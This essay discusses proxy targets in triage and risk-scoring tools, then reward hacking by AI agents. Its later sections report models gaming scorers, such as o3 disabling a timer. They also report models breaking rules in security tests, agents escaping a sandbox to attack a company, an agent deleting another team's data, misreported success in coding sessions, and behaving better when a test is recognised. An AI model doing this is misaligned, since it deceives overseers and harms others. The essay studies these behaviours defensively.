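The five-year score ranks the 62-year-old first, although the 30-year-old would gain three times as many years. The score counts at most five years of gain, so it leaves out the decades that a young person might live afterwards. Young patients may also survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their scores further.

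The cancer patient comes last for a different reason. Their liver still works, so they would probably survive most of the five years without a transplant, and most of the harm from the tumour would come after that. Waiting is still dangerous, because the cancer may spread until a transplant can no longer cure it. A score that rises only when death is near could rise too late. The size of these effects for real patients depends on the survival estimates for people like them.

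One reason for a short horizon is that estimates of survival over twenty years have to come from people who had transplants long ago, with older surgery and drugs. Another is that a lifetime horizon would move livers from older patients to younger ones, which many people would consider unfair. The choice of horizon is therefore partly a moral decision, even though it appears in the score as a technical setting.

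The scheme seems to have worked on average. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after transplant did not get worse. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and some groups could still have waited longer despite the average improvement.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records that the service updated the estimates behind the score on October 4, 2022. Updating the estimates can correct a poor prediction, but it doesn't lengthen the period the score covers. A wider review followed, and in March 2025 British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* invited patients to help decide whether the scheme should continue in its current form, noting that people had raised concerns about it. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for independent peer review of the score, partly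 because the weight given to each variable was unclear. The review committee has since finished, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the implementation.

### California's ten models

California predicts several outcomes at once instead of looking for a single better target. Its Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) runs Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, which covered about 13.4 million people in the data used to design its new scoring system. Public and private managed care plans look after most members and have used their own scoring tools, many of which are proprietary and focus on past cost and hospital use. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) sets out a public replacement for these tools.

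It consists of ten models, five for adults and five for children. Each predicts whether a member will have at least one of a list of outcomes in the next 12 months:

| Model | Examples of outcomes for adults |
|---|---|
| Physical health events | Death, an unplanned admission, three or more emergency visits |
| Behavioural health events | Overdose, self-harm, a psychiatric admission |
| Underuse of physical health care | No primary care visit despite recent hospital use; too little diabetes medication |
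| Underuse of behavioural health care | A mental health diagnosis but no follow-up visit |
| Social risk | Housing insecurity, identified from addresses of shelters and similar programmes |

A cost model would probably give a low score to a person with diabetes who stops collecting insulin. The underuse models instead predict the missing prescriptions.

Underuse is an imperfect measure of unmet need. One of the outcomes is having no medical or pharmacy claims in the coming year after having none in the previous two. Some of those people are cut off from care, but others are healthy and have no reason to see a doctor. Most of the other outcomes require a diagnosis, a prescription or a hospital visit already on record, so a person with undiagnosed diabetes can't count as underusing insulin. DHCS also had to leave people with both Medicaid and Medicare out of the underuse models because it can't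 see their Medicare claims, so care they received would have looked like missing care.

### The highest tier wins

Software converts each model's score to low, medium or high risk, and a member's overall tier is the highest of the five. This protects members with one serious problem that averaging the scores could hide. However, a person likely to die within the year can be in the same top tier as a person likely to miss a dental check-up. The rule resembles Allegheny County's use of the highest score in a household, but the health plan also sees the separate tiers and can respond to the particular problem.

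DHCS wanted no more than about 10% of members in the top tier, because health plans could not contact many more. It considered three ways to divide those places among the models. For each, the table gives the recall (the share of people with at least one of the outcomes who were in the top tier) and the number of people flagged per person who went on to have an outcome.

| How to set the thresholds | Recall, adults | Flagged per outcome, adults | Recall, children | Flagged per outcome, children |
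|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flag the same share from each model | 21.6% | 2.01 | 21.5% | 2.21 |
| 2. Give each model the same recall | 22.6% | 1.75 | 24.1% | 1.97 |
| 3. Maximize overall recall | 23.3% | 1.80 | 24.5% | 2.00 |

Recall is low mainly because the model can flag only 10% of adults. About 31% of all adults had at least one of the physical underuse outcomes, so even a perfect model would miss more than two-thirds of them.

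DHCS chose the second option because of its effect on particular groups, although its recall was less than one percentage point lower than the third's. Under the first option, the top tier included only 13% of the Spanish-speaking adults and 11% of the Asian adults who later had an outcome. Under the third, the figures were 16% and 15%. Under the second, both groups came within a fifth of the statewide average. Underuse accounts for more of the predicted risk in these groups, and models of hospital events do worse for people who have used hospitals less. For example, when the model for behavioural health events flagged the top 5%, its recall was 49% for Spanish speakers and 70% for adults overall.

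New enrollees were the only adults who still fell short, because their records contain too little information. Among children, boys fell short because one of the underuse outcomes, a missed chlamydia test, applies only to girls aged 16 and 17. DHCS kept that outcome because it judged that it reflected a real gap in care.

These comparisons are useful, but they measure every group against the outcomes the models predict, so they would not reveal whether doctors diagnose one group's illnesses less often.

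None of the ten models estimates benefit from outreach, although DHCS describes the system as finding the people "most likely to benefit" from it. DHCS also calls the number of people flagged per outcome the "number needed to treat", which its glossary defines as the number a plan must flag to prevent one bad event. But a figure of 1.75 means that 57% of the adults flagged had an outcome, and contacting them might have changed many of those outcomes or none. The underuse models also have an easy task in one respect, since 63% of the adults eligible for the physical underuse model had one of its outcomes.

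Still, DHCS calculated that in 2023 the system would have led to assessments for 629,247 adults and 351,177 children who would not have had one under earlier rules. The thresholds need to be updated, though. When DHCS applied them to data from late 2024, they flagged 12.1% of adults, mostly because the system predicted more underuse, and DHCS reset the thresholds before launch.

DHCS's 2026 edition of the *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* adds three models for pregnancy and the months after it, bringing the total to thirteen. The new models have their own tier and do not yet affect the overall one. Health plans had to submit implementation plans by September 25, 2026, and must start using the tiers on January 1, 2027, according to DHCS's *Submission Instructions for PHM Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering (RSST) Implementation Plans* (2026).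 Evidence on whether the outreach improves health can come only after health plans start using the tiers.

### Keeping the label and changing the inputs

Sometimes an agency has no better label to switch to. For such cases, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* proposes keeping the biased label but restricting the model's inputs. An embedding turns a text into a long list of numbers. General-purpose embeddings capture almost anything that distinguishes one text from another, including clues to the writer's sex. A rubric embedding contains only a language model's scores of the text on criteria that experts have chosen.

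The researchers tested the idea on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, as the truth and then corrupted them, adding b points on average to men's scores and subtracting b points from women's. They trained models on the corrupted scores and measured bias by giving each application male and then female cues, such as names and pronouns. For this kind of corruption, they proved that:

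gap in predictions = gap when trained on true scores + 2b × D

D is how much changing the cues shifts the estimated probability, given the model's inputs, that the applicant is male. With general-purpose embeddings, D was 0.91 and the gap with true scores was −0.64 points, slightly in favour of women. If b is 1, the formula gives a gap of about 1.2 points in favour of men. An agency that can't reduce b can still reduce D by choosing inputs that contain little information about the applicant's sex.

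The rubric had 396 criteria on matters such as coursework, grades and work experience. The model that used it showed almost no gap at any level of corruption. It also selected more women, and a class with higher true scores, than any other method tested. With general-purpose embeddings, almost no women remained in the top fifth when b was 2.5. Even after names, pronouns and similar cues were removed from the applications, a model could still guess the applicant's sex from what was left with an AUC of 81.3%, compared with 61.7% from the rubric. A model with both kinds of embedding predicted the corrupted scores better than the rubric model did, but the true scores worse, as the theory of added inputs would suggest.

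A clinic could try the same approach on its inbox. A rubric for patients' messages might record the symptom, when it began and whether it is getting worse, and leave out greetings and length. A model trained on nurses' past decisions could then no longer rank a message higher for its polite opening, and the short message about a heavy arm would be at less of a disadvantage.

But the label would still determine how much each criterion counts. If nurses had forwarded too few messages about numbness, the model would learn to give numbness little weight. The researchers found this weakness in their own data. Their rubric recorded what applicants had studied, yet when they corrupted the scores in favour of those who had studied economics, business or engineering, the quality of the selected class fell as the advantage grew. For the same reason, a hospital model trained on cost would still put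 expensive illnesses ahead of cheap but dangerous ones, even if it used a rubric of illnesses.

The method has not been tested in triage. The evidence comes from one admissions programme, where the researchers added the bias themselves. Building a good rubric also took a lot of time with experienced staff.

### What the law asks of operators

Legal duties concern how organizations handle data and scores more than whether the label is right. A 2024 rule from the US federal health department prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. It requires health programmes that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Programmes would not have to identify a tool that predicted cost from diagnoses alone, however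 biased its label, but the rule's general ban on discrimination would still cover it.

The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, comes closer to regulating the choice of label. It classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, along with systems that rank emergency calls. Developers of these systems must check their data for bias and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. For the 2019 hospital algorithm, an honest statement would have included the assumption that spending measured illness. Organizations that use a high-risk system have lighter duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee it, monitoring how it works and keeping its logs. Public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone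 them.

California's rules for Medi-Cal plans are more specific about what plans must do for people with high scores. Under DHCS's *PHM Policy Guide*, plans must try to reach at least everyone in the top tier, and they may not use the tiers to ration services that have their own eligibility rules. From 2028, they must contact people in the top tier within 45 days of receiving each month's list. A visit to a primary care doctor does not count as enough contact for someone flagged for missing mental health care. However, a plan no longer has to try to reach someone who drops out of the top tier before it has reached them.

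The guide requires plans to track whom they have contacted, but only encourages them to record how often people of each race decline outreach and how often outreach leads to a service. With those figures, DHCS could begin to estimate whom the outreach helps.

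## Objectives for more capable AI: what happens when a proxy is optimised

The systems described so far produce a score or a ranking, and people decide what to do with it. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by sending messages, booking appointments or editing files. Like the developers of triage tools, an agent's developers often base its objective on something that a computer already records, but the agent may be able to change that record.

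### One inbox scored on response time

Suppose a clinic judges its message queue by the average time patients wait for a reply. The clinic wants patients to get the care they need in time, and a fast reply usually helps. Ten messages are waiting when the nurse starts work. Nine are routine and take two minutes each. The tenth comes from the patient with the heavy arm and takes 20 minutes, because the nurse has to phone the patient and arrange an ambulance.

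| How the clinic handles the queue | Average response time | Time until the patient with the heavy arm gets help |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent message first | 29 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Quickest message first | 12.8 minutes | 38 minutes |
| An acknowledgement to everyone, then quickest first | 5.5 minutes | 48 minutes |
| An agent acknowledges and closes every message | Almost zero | Never |

The second row shows what a model that ranks by the proxy would do. Answering the quickest messages first gives the lowest average achievable with honest replies, and it puts the message about a possible stroke last. But the model can only reorder the ten messages, so it can delay this patient by at most 18 minutes.

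In the third row, the institution has changed its behaviour to score better on the proxy. If the clinic's funding depends on the average, a manager may tell the nurse to send everyone a one-minute acknowledgement that counts as a reply. The average more than halves, but every real answer arrives ten minutes later than before.

An agent that runs the inbox could do the same in seconds. It could also split an easy message into five threads that each count as a fast reply or, with access to the reporting software, alter the timestamps. If developers train the agent by rewarding a low average reply time, the training reinforces whatever lowers that average, even if nobody thought of it in advance.

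### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the institutional problem in 1975, when he wrote in a remark about monetary policy that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. People now usually put it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

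Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get players whose skill is less exceptional than their height. A clinic with a remarkably low average probably had an easy month as well as good nurses. A statistician who knows how noisy the measure is can allow for this.

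Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Cutting the wait for a reply from two days to four hours probably helps patients, but a reply after four seconds means no nurse has read the message. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. Clinics with plenty of nurses may reply quickly and also treat patients well, so a clinic that speeds up its replies without hiring more nurses may not treat patients any better. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversarial Goodhart as adversaries gaming the chosen proxy. The manager's acknowledgements and the agent's altered timestamps are both examples of this.

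The main problem for a model that only ranks people is a biased form of regressional Goodhart. Black patients' bills understated their illness before anyone built a model to predict those bills, and ranking patients by predicted bills did not by itself widen the gap between bills and illness. Adversarial Goodhart requires a person or software that can act on the measure.

The damage also depends on how much the measure can differ from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. If very large discrepancies are common enough, optimising the measure can worsen results on the goal.

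The clinic example shows why this matters more for agents. Some nurses type faster than others, but this can improve the average only a little, so a very good average still requires real work. But an agent with permission to edit the timestamps can produce a nearly perfect average without helping patients, and a search for the best score will tend to find that option.

### Objectives that leave something out

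Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a stronger result about objectives that include only some of the things people value. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. A constraint, such as limited time or money, stops all of them from rising together. The person gives a robot an objective that covers only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world, in steps the person can't predict, until the objective is as high as it can go.

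If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

The minimum might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives conditions under which it is disastrous. For any level of overall value u, however low, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the set of possible states worth at least u to be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The robot's objective then has a highest score within the set. But the robot can beat that score by lowering an omitted attribute further and raising one in the objective, as long as the omitted attribute has room to fall. The highest scores therefore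 lie outside the set, and a robot that reaches them leaves the person with less than u.

Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. To apply the same arithmetic to the clinic, suppose it values speed, messages closed, accuracy of advice and attention to dangerous symptoms, and that overall value is the sum of the four. The agent's objective includes only the first two.

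| Stage | Speed | Messages closed | Accuracy | Attention to danger | Agent's score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The agent's score rises throughout. Overall value also rises at first, because the clinic was too slow, but then falls below where it began. A manager who stopped checking after a successful first few months would miss the fall. The loss is limited here because accuracy and attention cannot fall below zero, whereas the theorem's unlimited losses require something that can get worse without limit.

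The result depends on the objective never changing and the optimiser never stopping, conditions that real systems only partly meet. A triage score is far from meeting them because it can order a list in only a limited number of ways. An agent with wide permissions comes closer, although a clinic would probably notice an extreme result such as response times falling to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. If the robot must leave every omitted attribute as it was, a suitably chosen objective can rise only when overall value rises. This is hard to arrange because the designer may not know what the objective omits. Alternatively, the designer can keep changing the objective. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. An objective made of the most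 sensitive attributes improves overall value for a while, provided that the robot reduces omitted attributes only when this raises its score. In the clinic, sensitivity is 1 ÷ (2 × the attribute's level). At the start, it is 0.5 for speed and 0.07 for accuracy, so speed is a good objective. By the middle row, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the clinic should stop or choose a new objective.

Economists study a related difficulty as the principal–agent problem, in which someone designs incentives for an agent whose actions they can't fully observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws this connection and reviews proposals to limit how hard a system optimises a misspecified objective.

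### From accidental loopholes to deliberate ones

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artefacts instead of improving the intended outcome. The definition covers both tampering with a test and neglecting any quality the test doesn't measure.

Early cases of AI systems exploiting a proxy were mostly accidental. In one well-known example, a program that controlled a boat in a racing game, but had no concept of a race, drove in circles to collect bonus items and never finished. Researchers then studied language models trained against a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared this proxy with a separate "gold" score as optimisation continued. The paper describes how a reward model might learn to favour long answers because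 informative answers tend to be long, so that training then produces longer answers that are no better. It also notes that the models it studied were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and that its findings might not hold for models that could.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. It also disabled the synchronisation that the timer relied on, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly. This is very similar to an inbox agent altering timestamps.

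METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, and on one task it occurred in every run. The difference may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second set, and those tasks may also have been harder.

Tests from 2026 show the same behaviour in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules about which systems they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to break the rules in some runs. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. In one task, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to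 try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

Cheating rates vary more widely on ordinary office and engineering tasks. The safety company Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists cheating in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with wide margins of error. In one scenario he describes, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The instruction left out the other team's work, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

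In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an attempt to cheat, and only eight of those attempts earned any reward. Hidden checks caught code that one model had written specifically for the visible functions.

Cheating rates from different settings are hard to compare. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that how often a model cheats in one setting does not predict how it behaves in another. Training seems to matter. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), two Claude models never cheated. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling without the same reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek comparison covers one family of models, so it is only suggestive.

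Cheating also occurs outside tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an analysis of real coding sessions that looked for agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find a way to score well.

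### Where the comparison with triage holds

With both triage tools and AI agents, nobody measures the target directly. A programmer wants working code, but the training process records whether the code passes some tests, which can be very different. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Looking only at the pass rate would be like checking a hospital algorithm's scores against cost instead of illness.

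The problem of evaluating a system by its proxy also applies to more capable AI. Counting removals of children from their homes made Allegheny County's screening look more accurate, whether or not children were safer. An agent that tampers with its score likewise appears to have done good work.

But the hospital's algorithm was a fixed score. It did not search for loopholes, and it could not order tests or raise anyone's bill. Its error stayed much the same from year to year, so researchers could measure it with a single audit of old records. An audit of an agent, however, covers only the shortcuts the agent has taken so far, and closing one may lead it to another. When Kouremetis added instructions against cheating, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

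Some writers use "reward hacking" more broadly. Rogero applies it to a study in which models trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia. "Proxy input" describes this fault better, because the models took no actions. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can fix the X-ray models with better data, while an agent's permissions also need attention.

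Tests for reward hacking measure how often a model cheats but seldom who is harmed, which the triage studies help to show. An inbox agent that closed difficult messages to save time would most harm patients whose messages take longest to handle, perhaps because they need an interpreter. Its cheating would have the same effect as label bias. Nearly all the tests involve programming or cybersecurity, so how often this would happen is unknown.

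### Can a capable model work out what its users mean?

One response to these worries is that a modern language model, unlike the program in the boat race, can infer what people want. A clinic that asked it for fast replies would not need to add that a stroke should be handled before a prescription refill.

This is largely right about understanding. When METR asked o3 whether the plan that disabled the timer followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. There is also evidence that behaviour has improved. OpenAI's safety overview reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's tests also suggests improvement.

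However, o3's answers show that a model can identify the user's intention and still act against it. METR tried adding different instructions to a task in which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. The rate stayed at 80% when METR told the model not to cheat, rose to 95% when it asked for methods the designer had probably intended, and fell to 70% when it said the work would help Alzheimer's research. With 20 runs for each instruction, these changes could be due to chance. Instructions worked better in Kouremetis's more recent test, where the strictest wording cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, although it increased cheating in four of the 22 models.

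Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested what a model does when the company's leaders value one thing and its automatic grader rewards another. They trained one copy of o3 on documents claiming that the leaders value honesty while the grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying. They trained a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. Each copy then had to promise not to edit a certain file, although the task required editing it. According to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a late version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of cases when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

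钟 (2026) reports in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* that the grader's influence grew during training, while a similar comparison of users with developers showed almost no change. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the 87% does not describe a publicly available product. The result still suggests that training on scores can teach a model to act on what it infers about the grader, and a better understanding of people would not prevent that.

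Low cheating rates in tests may also overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial environment, so the result is only a reason for caution.

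A model that always tried to do what its users meant would be less likely to exploit loopholes, but it would still face the problems that the triage studies found. It could infer that a county wants to house people in danger, but it could not detect danger that leaves no record, and it would have no basis for weighing homelessness against jail if the county had never decided how to.

### Six steps for writing an objective

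The evidence suggests a procedure for choosing an objective. Each step below rests on separate findings, and none of the studies tested them together.

1. **Name the intended target.** Write it in plain words before looking at the available data. Staff can't use a score properly if they don't know, for instance, whether it measures harm or removal.
2. **List whose decisions create the label.** For a hospital bill, these include the patient's decision to seek care and the doctor's decision to treat. For an agent, the list must include the agent's own actions.
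3. **Test against a second measure, by group.** A comparison of this kind exposed the hospital's cost label.
4. **Keep one measure out of training.** A hidden check can catch work that an agent has tailored to the visible ones.
5. **Review a random sample of low-ranked cases.** Otherwise nobody learns the outcome for people whom the system passed over.
6. **Set conditions for changing the target.** An objective can be useful at first and harmful later, and the agent's own score won't show when that happens.

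### An agent that runs a clinic inbox

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to read patients' messages, answer routine ones and pass the rest to staff. Its doctors and nurses might specify that a patient whose symptoms could become dangerous should reach a clinician in time to prevent it, and that everyone else should get a correct answer within two working days. The two-day limit protects patients with minor problems from waiting indefinitely. If the clinic also wanted to favour patients whom a quick reply would help most, it would need to predict how much each patient would benefit, which it can't do from message records alone.

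Listing the decisions behind each possible label rules out several. The agent determines response time, because it sends the replies and closes the messages. Nurses' forwarding decisions may reflect a patient's writing style, and clinicians' advice may reflect which appointments are free. A better label would be urgency ratings by clinicians who read past messages away from the queue, with greetings and other stylistic details removed from the messages. The clinic can still track response time, but it should keep the clock in software that the agent can't edit, and the clock should stop only when a reply deals with the patient's question.

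Limiting the agent's permissions is a rough way to hold the omitted attributes fixed. The agent doesn't need to delete messages, merge threads or change appointment schedules, so the clinic should not let it.

For the second measure, the clinic could count emergency visits and hospital admissions in the week after each message. Among patients the agent rated equally urgent, the clinic would compare these outcomes by race, language, type of insurance and message length. If patients who write short messages end up in hospital more often than others with the same rating, the agent is probably ranking them too low. This measure misses people who stay at home with a serious illness, so the clinic needs another source of data.

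Each month, a nurse could phone randomly chosen patients and ask whether the problem got better and whether they understood the reply. The clinic should keep the answers away from the agent and out of its developers' training data. It should also avoid using them to choose between versions of the agent, because they would then become another target. Because the calls are about real messages, the agent can't recognise those messages as a test.

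Suppose the agent rates 6,000 messages a month as routine, and 1% of them, or 60, describe something dangerous. If clinicians read a random sample of 300, they will find three dangerous messages on average, and the chance that they find none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At two minutes per message, this takes ten hours a month. But if 5% of the messages come from patients who write in Spanish, the sample will contain only about 15 of theirs. If 1% of the Spanish messages are dangerous, the chance of finding none is 86%. The clinic would have to review that group separately, by reading all 300 of its messages. Reviewers should see the original message without the agent's rating or summary, so that neither influences them.

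The clinic should also decide beforehand which results would make it intervene. It might return the ranking to nurses if more than 1% of the sampled messages turn out to be dangerous, or if response times improve for two months while the share of missed dangers does not fall. Someone at the clinic needs the authority to switch the agent off without asking the vendor.

If the agent finds a loophole, such as a stock reply that stops the clock, METR recommends correcting the scoring function. It warns that penalising the agent in training each time a monitor catches it can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A clinic with several agents should also keep the loophole out of any log they share. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had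 been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

A clinic may have reason to change the target even when there is no cheating. If patients with dangerous symptoms already reach a nurse within minutes, getting faster helps little, and wrong answers to routine questions may have become the bigger problem. The clinic should then rewrite the objective around accuracy. If the measure it had kept out of training is now part of the target, it should choose a new one to keep out.
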